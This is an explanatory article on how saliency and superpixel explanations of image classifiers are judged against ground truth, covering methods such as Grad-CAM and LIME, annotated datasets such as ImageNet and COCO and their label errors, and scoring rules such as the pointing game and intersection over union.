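# Ground truth for evaluating saliency and superpixel explanations of image classifiers

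## What is a saliency or superpixel explanation, and when is it correct?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for every category on a fixed list, such as "duck" or "tennis ball". Most classifiers today are neural networks. Their behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights that training sets automatically, and nobody can tell from those weights why a particular photograph got a particular answer. A saliency or superpixel explanation is a picture meant to mark the parts of the photograph that led the network to its answer. Researchers have devised many procedures for making these explanations, and Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti point out in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) that the results often disagree. The usual way to choose between procedures is to compare the marked region with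 an outline that a person drew around the object, which makes sense only if a correct explanation would mark the object.

A classifier is a function f whose input, x, is the list of pixel values in an image. The network that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* takes 150,528 numbers (224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each) and returns one score per class. An explanation concerns one image and one class at a time, so f(x) will mean the score of that class. Some researchers use the probability of the class instead. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred the raw score in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, because the probability of "duck" can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

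### Saliency maps

A saliency map gives each pixel of an image a number for its importance to the classifier's output. Software usually displays the map as a heatmap over the image. An explanation method is any procedure that produces a saliency map or a superpixel explanation (described below) for a given classifier and image.

The oldest of the common methods uses gradients. Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A neural network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image (the first-order Taylor expansion). The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixel values, and a single backward pass, the same calculation used in training, computes them all. Each pixel has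 three derivatives, one per colour, and the map keeps the largest in absolute value. A bright pixel is therefore one where a slight change of colour would change the score a lot. The paper says one can expect that "such pixels correspond to the object location in the image", but gives no argument for this.

Raw gradient maps tend to be noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced, works on an inner layer of the network instead. A convolutional network turns the image into a stack of small grids called feature maps, each recording roughly where some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the derivative of the class score with respect to every entry in the last stack, then averages the derivatives over each grid to get one weight per feature map. It adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative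 totals to zero, leaving only evidence in favour of the class. For the networks in the original paper, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which Grad-CAM enlarges to the size of the photograph. The heatmap can't trace a fine outline, however smooth it looks, because it is built from only 196 numbers.

An explanation can also come from hiding parts of the image instead of examining the inside of the network. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the photograph and recorded the score of the correct class at each position. The places where the score fell most are the important ones. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made "Pomeranian" much less probable, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". They concluded from such drops that the network locates the object itself rather than relying on its surroundings. The figure behind this conclusion shows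 three photographs, so it is better evidence about those photographs than about the network in general.

### Superpixel explanations

Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) observe in the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that individual pixels in isolation give no useful clue to a classifier's decision, and that methods built on them are vulnerable to noise no human viewer would notice. Some explanations therefore use superpixels instead. A superpixel is a connected group of similarly coloured pixels treated as one unit. A segmentation algorithm divides the image into superpixels so that every pixel belongs to exactly one. LIME's default segmentation algorithm, quickshift, groups pixels by three colour coordinates and two position coordinates, according to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021).

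A superpixel explanation gives each superpixel an importance number. LIME, the best-known method, estimates these numbers by hiding random sets of superpixels and measuring how the class score changes. A positive number means that the superpixel is evidence for the class, and a negative number means that it is evidence against it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, applied it to a photograph for which Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. Each class got its own explanation, and the one for "electric guitar" showed the fretboard, which made it easier to understand why the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. The same image can therefore have several correct explanations, one for each class.

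### Two things called ground truth

Judging whether an explanation is correct requires a reference to compare it with, usually called "ground truth". Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two uses of the term. It can refer to the features that make the label true in the world, such as the duck in a picture labeled "duck". It can also refer to the features that influence a particular model's output. They adopt the second use, under which an explanation should describe how the model arrives at its prediction even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. In this sense, a ground-truth explanation is the true contribution of each image region to the classifier's output.

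The difference matters most when the classifier is bad. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad one to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. Snow was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in a dataset without being part of what the label means. When this classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf, a correct explanation marks the snow. An explanation that marked the animal would look more sensible, but it would be false and would hide the classifier's reliance on snow.

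In a less contrived case, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then checked the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, the retrained network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set, compared with the original network's 82% at test time. The improvement is evidence that the maps had highlighted a real cue, but it does not show that they were right pixel by pixel.

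### Faithfulness, plausibility and agreement with an annotation

An explanation's faithfulness, plausibility and correctness about the world are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the classifier used, and plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) stresses that an explanation can have either property without the other. In its example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may leave the judge worse off than an obviously poor one, because the judge will believe the convincing one. An explanation can also be objectively right about the world and still be unfaithful, because the model may have reached the same conclusion another way (*Benchmarking Faithfulness*, 2023).

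The remaining property is agreement with an object annotation, which is a bounding box (a rectangle) or a mask (an exact outline) that marks where an object is in an image. An annotator can draw a mask of a duck without ever having seen the classifier, so agreement with the mask doesn't directly measure faithfulness. It also differs somewhat from plausibility. A later paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), reports that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely an explanation resembles highlights that people made. Researchers also measure it by asking people directly. Someone highlighting the evidence for "duck" might include the pond, which a mask of the duck leaves out.

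The literature does not always distinguish between these. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) defines fidelity, another word for faithfulness, as the extent to which an explanation reflects the model's behaviour. Under that heading, it lists both tests that remove pixels and tests that measure overlap with object masks. Selvaraju and colleagues go further and define a good visual explanation partly by whether it localises the target category in the image. By that standard, the snow explanation of the wolf classifier is bad.

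### The duck classifier

A common way to put a number on a region's contribution is to intervene: change the region, leave the rest of the image as it was, and see what happens to the score. For a region S of an image x,

importance of S = f(x) − f(x with S altered).

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use this formula to define their ground truth, and they note that many explanation methods, including LIME, are based on the same idea.

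A hypothetical classifier, simple enough to need no explanation method, adds 0.6 to its "duck" score if a duck's head is visible and 0.3 if water is visible. It ignores everything else, including the feet. A photograph of a duck beside a pond, with head, feet and water all in view, scores 0.9. Hiding the head lowers the score to 0.3, so the head's importance is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. By the same calculation, the water's importance is 0.3 and the feet's is 0.

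| Region | Score with the region altered | Importance | Inside the duck's mask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Water | 0.6 | 0.3 | No |
| Feet | 0.9 | 0 | Yes |

The correct explanation assigns 0.6 to the head, 0.3 to the water and 0 to the feet. The duck's mask includes the feet, which contribute nothing, and excludes the water, which contributes a third of the score. An explanation that coloured the whole duck evenly would match the mask exactly and probably satisfy most viewers, but it would be wrong about this classifier.

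The numbers are this neat because the rule is a sum. If the classifier instead scored 0.9 whenever the head or the water was visible, hiding either one would leave the score at 0.9. The formula would then give both an importance of zero, even though hiding both would reduce the score to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues encountered this problem in experiments with text, where a procedure that removed features one by one did badly on decision trees because changing a single feature often had no effect on the prediction. When regions can substitute for each other, an explanation method also has to alter them in combination and then decide how to divide the importance among them.

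Gradient maps measure how a classifier's output responds to tiny changes in each pixel's colour. No such change can hide the duck's head, so every derivative of the duck rule is zero and its gradient map is blank. Trained networks respond more smoothly, so their maps are seldom blank, but changing a region slightly can still have quite a different effect from removing it.

### Why the right answer is usually unknown

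Nobody wrote down a rule for a trained network, as one can for the duck classifier. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect each weight and compute the score of any image, but none of those numbers records how much the duck's head contributed. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that a fully faithful explanation would arguably be the entire description of the model, which for a deep network is of no use to a human reader. Researchers therefore use indirect measures, which rest on differing assumptions and can lead to different verdicts. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same point about language models.

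For very simple models, we can know which features a correct explanation should identify. Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and sparse logistic regressions that used at most ten features for any one input, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. However, these models classified product reviews, and a good result on them does not carry over to a deep network that classifies photographs. For such a network, Selvaraju and colleagues used maps made by masking patches of the image as a substitute for ground truth. Over 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard annotated collection, the rank correlation with these maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, an improved gradient method (a value of 1 would mean that the two maps ranked all regions in the same order). Both correlations are low, and the masking maps were themselves produced by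 an explanation method.

The intervention formula doesn't fully determine whether an explanation is correct either, because a photograph can be altered in more than one way. A photograph doesn't show what was behind the duck's head, so whoever removes the head must put something in its place. Zeiler and Fergus used a grey square. Later researchers used a patch of random pixel values, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), LIME fills hidden superpixels with a reference colour that the user chooses in advance, while *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) uses a second network to paint in a realistic background. Any of these replacements can leave traces that affect the classifier's output. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid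 this problem by using computer-generated images.

The duck rule depends only on whether the head is visible, so every replacement that hides it gives 0.6. A trained network might score the same photograph 0.9 unaltered, 0.35 with a grey patch over the head, and 0.5 with reeds painted over it. The head's importance would then be 0.55 using the grey patch and 0.4 using the reeds. Both subtractions are correct, and there is no reason in the photograph to prefer either.

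## What do the standard image datasets contain, and why are explanations tested on them?

The correct explanation for a trained network's output is not known, but several large public datasets contain photographs in which annotators have outlined objects, so the positions of those objects are known. Researchers built most of these datasets between 2005 and 2021 to train and test object-recognition programs, and others later adopted them as the usual material for testing explanations. How well they suit this second use depends on which objects the annotators marked and what instructions they received.

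### ImageNet and its offshoots

ImageNet is a collection of 14,197,122 photographs sorted by concepts from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. People who test a classifier "on ImageNet" almost always use a smaller set with 1,000 classes, made for a yearly competition called the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC). The 2012 version has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Its classes range from household objects to 120 breeds of dog. The organisers keep the test labels secret, so researchers usually report results on the validation images.

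The organisers searched for each class's name and synonyms, in several languages, on image search engines. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then read a definition of the class and judged whether each candidate photograph contained such an object. Several workers voted on each photograph, and a difficult class such as "Burmese cat" needed more votes than "cat". Each photograph received exactly one label, the class whose search had found it.

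The boxes were drawn in a separate round. One worker drew a box around one object, a second checked the box, and a third checked whether every object of that class had one. The box had to be the smallest rectangle containing all visible parts of the object. The 50,000 validation images have 64,058 boxes, and 523,966 of the training images also have boxes. Only objects of the labeled class get a box, so a dog in a photograph labeled "tennis ball" has none. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 200 images from each of ten categories and found that 97.9% of the images had all their boxes and 99.2% of the boxes were tight.

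ImageNetV2 is a set of newer photographs for the same 1,000 classes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected it for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* to test whether classifiers do as well on new photographs as on the validation images that researchers had used for years. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, with photographs from Flickr and workers from Mechanical Turk, but accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The set has three versions, each with ten photographs per class, which differ in how often workers accepted the photographs. According to *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids* (2022), the Threshold0.7 version contains photographs that at least 70% of workers had picked for the class.

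Recht and colleagues' Threshold0.7 contains 10,000 photographs and was released without bounding boxes. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) added 18,532 boxes in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*. They needed separate photographs for tuning object-localization methods, because tuning on the validation images would have biased the final comparison on those images.

ImageNet-S has masks instead of boxes. Gao, Li and colleagues (2021) created it in *Large-scale Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation* to test programs that learn to divide photographs into objects without human labels. They dropped classes that have no clear outline, such as "bookshop" and "valley", and kept 919. Fifteen annotators drew the outlines with 400 to 500 points per image, and four inspectors checked them. There are masks for 39,842 of ImageNet's validation images and for ten training images per class. In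 the validation images, the annotators outlined every object from the 919 classes, whatever the original label was, and marked confusing areas as "ignore" so they would not count.

### Scenes, birds and very small pictures

PASCAL VOC, the older competition that ILSVRC was modelled on, ran from 2005 to 2012 and has 20 everyday classes, such as aeroplane, cat and sofa. It was designed to compare programs on several tasks, including naming objects, drawing boxes around them and outlining them. Russakovsky and colleagues count 21,738 images in the 2012 edition. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) gives 11,000 images with more than 27,000 boxed objects, almost 7,000 of which also have detailed outlines. The smaller count probably leaves out the test images. The dataset was small enough for a small group of annotators to label each of the 20 classes wherever it appeared, so one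 image can have several labels.

Lin and colleagues built COCO because they thought existing datasets had too many uncluttered images of single objects. A search for "dog" mostly returns large, centred dogs, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car" and got cluttered everyday scenes. COCO has 328,000 images with 2.5 million outlined objects in 91 categories, an average of 7.7 objects per image compared with 2.3 in PASCAL VOC. Eight Mechanical Turk workers looked for categories in each image and eight marked the individual objects. A single worker then outlined each object, and three to five others judged the outline. Only about one worker in three passed the training task for outlining. *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives lower totals for COCO, 80 object categories and 1.5 million objects, probably because the published annotations cover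 fewer categories than the original paper.

Google's Open Images is much larger, with 9,178,275 Flickr photographs and labels from 19,794 classes, 600 of which also have boxes (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018, *The Open Images Dataset V4*). Its creators built it for research on classification, detection and relationships between objects, such as a person riding a horse. Nobody could check every photograph for almost 20,000 classes, so classifiers proposed labels and people accepted or rejected them. If no classifier proposed a class for a photograph, the photograph has no label for that class, even if the object is plainly visible. Google's annotators drew 90% of the boxes by clicking on the top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points of the object. For the rest, a program proposed boxes and people checked them. Version 5 added masks.

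CUB-200-2011 contains 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species and was made to test whether programs can tell similar species apart. Each photograph shows one species and comes with a box and a mask for the bird. The dataset also gives the positions of parts such as the beak and lists attributes such as the colour of the wings. Choe and colleagues added 1,000 photographs and drew boxes on them by hand, but used a neural network to produce the masks. On the original test photographs, the network's masks scored 89.0 out of 100 when compared with the human ones.

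MNIST and CIFAR-10 have no location annotations. MNIST consists of handwritten digits on blank backgrounds. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, labeled by paid students. Neither dataset is in the following table.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Labels per image | Location annotation | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ILSVRC 2012) | 1,281,167 training, 50,000 validation, 100,000 test | 1,000 | One | Boxes on all validation and test images and 523,966 training images | Competition in naming and locating objects |
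| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 per version | 1,000 | One | 18,532 boxes on one version, added later | Testing classifiers on new photographs |
| ImageNet-S | 1,183,322 training, 12,419 validation, 27,423 test | 919 | One or more | Masks on validation and test images and about 9,000 training images | Segmentation without human labels |
| PASCAL VOC 2012 | 21,738 | 20 | One or more | Boxes, with masks for almost 7,000 objects | Competition in naming, locating and outlining objects |
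| COCO | 328,000 | 91 | Usually several | Masks for 2.5 million objects | Understanding everyday scenes |
| CUB-200-2011 | 11,788 | 200 | One | Boxes, masks and part positions | Telling bird species apart |
| Open Images V4 | 9,178,275 | 19,794 (600 with boxes) | Usually several | 15,440,132 boxes | Classification, detection and object relationships |

### From locating objects to judging explanations

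Scoring explanations with boxes grew out of the ILSVRC localisation task, which the organisers introduced in 2011. Until then, a program only had to name the object, and it could do so from the surroundings. The new task required a program to name the class and draw a box around one example of it, to test whether programs learn the appearance of the object itself. The organisers removed classes that nobody could sensibly box, such as "New Zealand beach".

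A correct box doesn't fully establish whether a program relies on an object's surroundings. A network trained on boxes can learn to draw them around ducks and still use the water to label them "duck". But the localization task provided boxes for every validation image, and researchers soon began using them to test explanations.

Drawing boxes is expensive, whereas image labels are comparatively cheap. This led to weakly supervised localisation, in which a program must find objects after training only on image labels. Class activation mapping (CAM), published in 2016, became the standard approach. It applies to networks that compute the score of a class by averaging over a grid of positions:

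class score = average over all positions (i, j) of f(i, j),

where f(i, j) is the score for that class from the part of the image around position (i, j). CAM displays these scores as a map before the network averages them. To get a box, a researcher rescales the map so that its highest value is 1, keeps the positions above a threshold (often 0.2), and draws the tightest box around them. Grad-CAM, described in the previous section, extends the idea to networks without the averaging step.

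CAM maps were poor at locating objects because they tended to cover only the most distinctive part, such as a bird's head. Later methods tried to spread the map over the whole object. One of them, Hide-and-Seek, covers random patches of the training images so that the network can't depend on the head alone. This is a sensible way to locate the whole bird. But if a classifier uses only the head, the small map explains it correctly, and the fuller map describes a different network, trained in a different way.

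Methods seemed to be improving steadily, as the published share of ImageNet images on which both class and box were right rose from 43.6% to 48.7%. But when Choe and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same tuning budget for every method, none of the five later methods they tested on all three of their datasets beat CAM on average. They also argue that image labels alone cannot always determine where the object is, for example if water predicts "duck" better than a duck's feet do.

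Localisation maps and saliency maps both assign one number to each position, so the same software can score both. Choe and colleagues note that saliency methods can be used to locate objects but were seldom tested that way, and they included several in their comparison. Scoring explanations this way is still common. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on eight networks, partly by checking them against boxes and masks. The CAM-type methods had the highest box scores on most networks, but checking against the masks showed that these scores were high mostly because the test was easy rather than because the localisation was accurate.

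### Why researchers keep using them

Trained ImageNet classifiers are easy to get. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) evaluated 103 publicly released classifiers, 67 of which were trained with ImageNet labels. Someone who invents an explanation method can download a few of these networks and test the method the same day. Training a classifier on another dataset would take longer, and other researchers would not know how it behaves.

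The objects are also familiar. Most readers can see at once whether a heatmap lies on a dog, but few could do the same with a tumour in a medical scan. Lin and colleagues chose COCO's categories so that a four-year-old would easily recognise them. Familiar objects make a paper's examples easy to follow, but readers may also be tempted to accept an explanation because it looks right. Readers can recognise ImageNet's 120 dog breeds and CUB's 200 bird species as dogs and birds, but most don't know which feature separates one breed or species from another, so they can't tell whether an explanation highlights it.

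Groups that test explanation methods have good reason to download existing annotations, because making new ones takes so long. Kuznetsova and colleagues cite a median of 42 seconds per box for ILSVRC, including checks. At that rate, the validation boxes alone would take about 750 hours. Masks take longer. Lin and colleagues needed more than 22 hours per 1,000 outlines, or at least 55,000 hours for all 2.5 million.

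The last reason is that scores from different papers are easier to compare when the methods are tested on the same photographs and boxes. But sharing a dataset removes only one source of disagreement, and the scores often still aren't comparable. Nishankar and colleagues note that researchers frequently report conflicting findings because they use different settings for the same measures. Choe and colleagues found a similar problem in weakly supervised localisation, where researchers rescaled their maps differently and chose their thresholds in different ways, sometimes by looking at the test images.

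### What each dataset is good for

ImageNet suits tests that need one dominant object. In the average ImageNet class, the object fills 35.8% of the image, compared with 24.1% in PASCAL VOC. Large objects make the examples easy to read, but they also make it more likely that an explanation will fall inside the bounding box by chance. ImageNet-S provides masks for many of the same photographs, which allow a finer comparison.

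PASCAL VOC, COCO and Open Images allow a different test, because one photograph can contain several classes. If the classifier recognises both a dog and a car in a photograph, the explanations for "dog" and "car" should usually differ, and the annotations can be used to check whether the marked region moves from one object to the other. This test requires a classifier that can assign several classes to the same image, but ImageNet classifiers are usually trained to choose only one. To train this way on Open Images, Choe and colleagues removed all photographs with several labels and kept 100 classes, so their version of the dataset lacks the multi-label photographs that this test needs.

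CUB is well suited to testing explanations that depend on small details, because it marks the positions of parts such as the beak. Two similar species may differ only in the beak, and an explanation of why a classifier chose one of them can be compared with the beak's marked position. A mask of the whole bird would be too coarse for this. The marked positions still don't show whether the classifier used the beak or the colour of the wings to recognise the species.

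MNIST and CIFAR-10 are useful when a test requires training many classifiers, for example on images with a planted shortcut. ImageNet has about 24 times as many training images as CIFAR-10 and roughly 100 times as many pixels per image, according to Recht and colleagues, so each training run takes far more computation. But small images leave little room for surroundings. If a method works well on digits with a blank background, that doesn't show it can separate an object from its surroundings.

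### Wrong and missing labels

ImageNet's labels are much less reliable than its makers believed. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors, which implies that 99.7% of the labels are right. The latest audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), reports that about 12% of the labels on the 50,000 validation images are wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes. It also reports that 33.3% of the images contain objects from more than one class.

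The organisers divided the same pool of photographs at random into validation and test images, so the two sets should have similar error rates. The difference probably comes from how people checked the labels. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators, had them study each group of similar classes before they started, and showed them suggestions from several models. Some of the errors they found are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labeled "pier". Others took research to confirm, such as a photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" that shows a sidewinder, a nearly identical snake. They confirmed this by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

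The new labels, called ReImageNet, are not final either. The annotators were not wildlife experts, the suggestions may have influenced them, and a second round of checking is still going on. Guo compared ReImageNet with ReaL, a relabeling described in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), for which people judged labels proposed by models. Under Guo's rules, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to ReaL. The two agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the images. If they disagree on the other 14%, then only about 6% of the images have a label that both consider wrong, since (11.1 + 15.7 − 14) / 2 = 6.4. The overall error rate is therefore better established than the list of wrong labels, and anyone who removes mislabeled images before testing an explanation method will remove different images depending on which relabeling they use.

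Earlier estimates varied even more. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) first estimated the error rate at 6%, then raised it to nearly 20% after experts checked images that the automatic search had not flagged. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes other problems, including duplicate photographs, classes with overlapping definitions, and differences between the training and validation images. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports that a partial relabeling of 625 classes found no correct class for about 5% of the images.

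Even a correct label can cause problems when the photograph contains other objects. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) traces this to the original instructions, which told workers to confirm one proposed label and ignore everything else in the photograph. The label may not name the most prominent object. In an example from *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021), a photograph labelled "ox" also shows a barn and a fence, both of which are ImageNet classes. According to ImageNet, the competition's organisers allowed five guesses per photograph so that a program would not lose points for naming an object that is present but not annotated.

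This matters for explanations because the box is drawn around the labelled object. One of the photographs in the audit has the label "computer mouse" and also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. If a classifier predicts "computer keyboard", its prediction fits the photograph, and a correct explanation may well mark the keyboard, but the original dataset has a box only for the mouse. A researcher can avoid the mismatch by explaining the score for "computer mouse" instead, as Choe and colleagues do in their localisation tests, but then the explanation is no longer about the classifier's prediction.

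A wrong label does not always make a box useless. The box around the sidewinder is still usable because the snake is in the same place whatever it is called, but if a photograph of a suspension bridge is labeled "pier", there is no right place for the box. The share of useless boxes could therefore be lower than the share of wrong labels.

Label errors are more common among the photographs that classifiers get wrong, which are the ones people most want explained. Guo found that a ResNet-50, a widely used network, misclassified a quarter of the validation images, and that 28% of those had a wrong label. Among the 1,892 images that 66 classifiers all got wrong, 61% had a wrong label. Someone who collects such images to find out why classifiers fail will often be explaining a correct prediction.

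Volkov and colleagues estimate that ImageNetV2 also has wrong labels, on at least 436 of its 10,000 images. They counted only images on which two strong models agreed with each other, so the true number may be much higher. Gao and colleagues started from an earlier relabeling when they drew the masks for ImageNet-S, but still had to correct 296 wrong labels and add missing classes to 942 label sets. Even so, only 8.6% of the images they outlined have more than one class, compared with 33.3% in ReImageNet. Part of the difference comes from the 81 classes they dropped, but the two groups also had different rules about which objects to look for. CIFAR-10 is cleaner, as Guo collected votes from about 50 people per image and found only 0.8% of its test labels wrong.

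### Problems with the boxes and masks

Some objects have the right label but no outline. Open Images has good masks for many objects, but Choe and colleagues found that many others had none, so they had to mark regions to leave out of the score. Without these exclusions, an explanation that marks two dogs can lose points because the annotator outlined only one. In ImageNet, the check of ten categories found missing boxes in 2.1% of the images, mostly where the object was very small, blurred or in heavy shadow. More ImageNet objects lack boxes because each image has a single label and annotators weren't supposed to box other classes.

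Boxes also include background. A round ball fills only 78.5% (π/4) of the tightest square around it, and a snake lying diagonally fills far less of its box. An explanation that marks the sand between the snake's coils counts as correct because the sand is inside the box. Masks avoid this problem by following the object's outline, but they don't show which part of the object matters.

People also disagree about where an object ends. The annotators of Open Images had to ask whether a strap is part of a camera and whether water is part of a fountain. Annotators in some parts of the world drew the box for "human hand" around the whole arm. Kuznetsova and colleagues responded by showing every annotator example boxes for each class, which makes the boxes consistent by setting a convention. If a classifier recognises a fountain by its water, whether the explanation agrees with the annotation can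 depend on that convention. Even under agreed rules, experts don't draw identical boxes. The overlap between two of their boxes is on average 88% of the area the two cover together.

More careful annotation can correct many of these faults. ReImageNet has boxes for several classes per image, and Volkov and colleagues mention the study of explanations as one possible use for them. But ReImageNet's annotators boxed the objects that a person notices on first looking at a photograph. The annotators of the other datasets likewise worked from a photograph and a list of classes, sometimes with a program's suggestions about what to look for. All of them were asked where the objects were, not what a classifier had used to recognise them, which they could not have found out by looking at the photograph.

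## How is an object annotation turned into a score for an explanation?

An object mask is a set of pixels, while a saliency map gives every pixel a number, so comparing them requires a scoring rule. Researchers mostly use four. The pointing game checks whether the most important pixel lies on the object. Intersection over union measures how well the high-valued part of the map overlaps with the object. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of total importance that lies on the object. Pixel average precision measures how well the map ranks the object's pixels above the others. The same map can score high under one rule and low under another.

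A tiny image is enough to show this. Suppose a photograph has only 100 pixels, 20 of which belong to a duck, and an explanation method distributes a total importance of 1 as follows:

| Region | Pixels | Importance of each pixel | Total importance | Inside the duck's mask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Water | 15 | 0.02 | 0.30 | No |
| Rest of the duck | 15 | 0.0133 | 0.20 | Yes |
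| Everything else | 65 | 0 | 0 | No |

### The pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. It counts a hit if the pixel with the highest importance lies on an object of the right class, and a miss otherwise. For each class,

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses),

and the final score is the average over all classes. The duck map scores a hit because its highest values are on the head. It would also score a hit if every other pixel in the image had an importance of 0.09, since only the highest value counts.

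A map can score well without covering the whole object, which suits explanations because a classifier may need only part of it, such as the head. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a map highlights the right object in a crowded scene. They gave each method the target class, so a classifier's wrong predictions didn't count against the map. They used the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, annotated with boxes, and 40,137 validation images from COCO, annotated with masks. They enlarged every target by a margin of 15 pixels because CAM's maps are only 7 cells across on the shorter side, too coarse to mark a location precisely. The margin helps most with small objects. A target of 30 by 30 pixels grows to 60 by 60, four times its original area.

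Pointing at an object that fills most of the picture is trivial. The paper therefore gives separate results for a difficult subset, in which the class covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. It also gives the score of a centre baseline, a guess that always points at the middle of the image without consulting the classifier. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for a network called GoogleNet:

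| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre baseline | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Excitation Backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

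An accuracy of 72.8% on VOC is only 3.3 points above the baseline of always pointing at the middle of the image. With another network, CNN-S, LRP scored 68.1% on VOC and 41.3% on the difficult subset, below the baseline on both. COCO is a better test because its objects are smaller and less often central, and every method clearly beat the baseline there.

The highest-scoring method is contrastive Excitation Backprop, a variant of the paper's own method. Excitation Backprop starts at the class score and works back through the network, at each layer dividing a probability among the neurons that contributed positively. The contrastive version does this for "elephant" and again for "not an elephant", then subtracts the second map from the first to remove regions they share, such as a zebra standing next to the elephant.

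### Intersection over union

Intersection over union (IoU) needs a definite region to compare with the mask, so the researcher first chooses a threshold and keeps only the pixels at or above it. Then

IoU = (pixels in both the kept region and the mask) / (pixels in at least one of them).

The result is 1 if the two regions are identical and 0 if they don't touch. The duck map gets three very different scores, depending on the threshold:

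| Threshold, as a share of the highest value | Pixels kept | Kept pixels on the duck | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 (head) | 5 | 5/20 = 0.25 |
| 15% | 20 (head and water) | 5 | 5/35 = 0.14 |
| 10% | 35 (head, water and rest of the duck) | 20 | 20/35 = 0.57 |

Lowering the threshold to 15% worsens the score because it adds the water before the rest of the duck. Lowering it a little further quadruples the score. The classifier and the map are the same in every row, and the explanation method does not imply any particular threshold.

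If a dataset has only box annotations, the researcher turns the kept pixels into a box, as with CAM, and computes its IoU with the annotated box. An image usually counts as correct if the IoU exceeds 0.5, and the localisation error is the percentage of images that fail this test.

Zhang and colleagues also ran this test on the ImageNet validation images, with a threshold tuned separately for each method, and the ranking changed. The contrastive method, which had won the pointing game on every network, had a localisation error of 57.0%, while the plain version had the lowest error of any method, 38.7%. The contrastive map usually marks only the part of an object that best distinguishes it from other classes, which helps with pointing but makes the box too small. A researcher choosing between the two versions would therefore recommend a different one depending on the score, even though both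 scores use the same kind of annotation.

### Boxes that ignore the classifier

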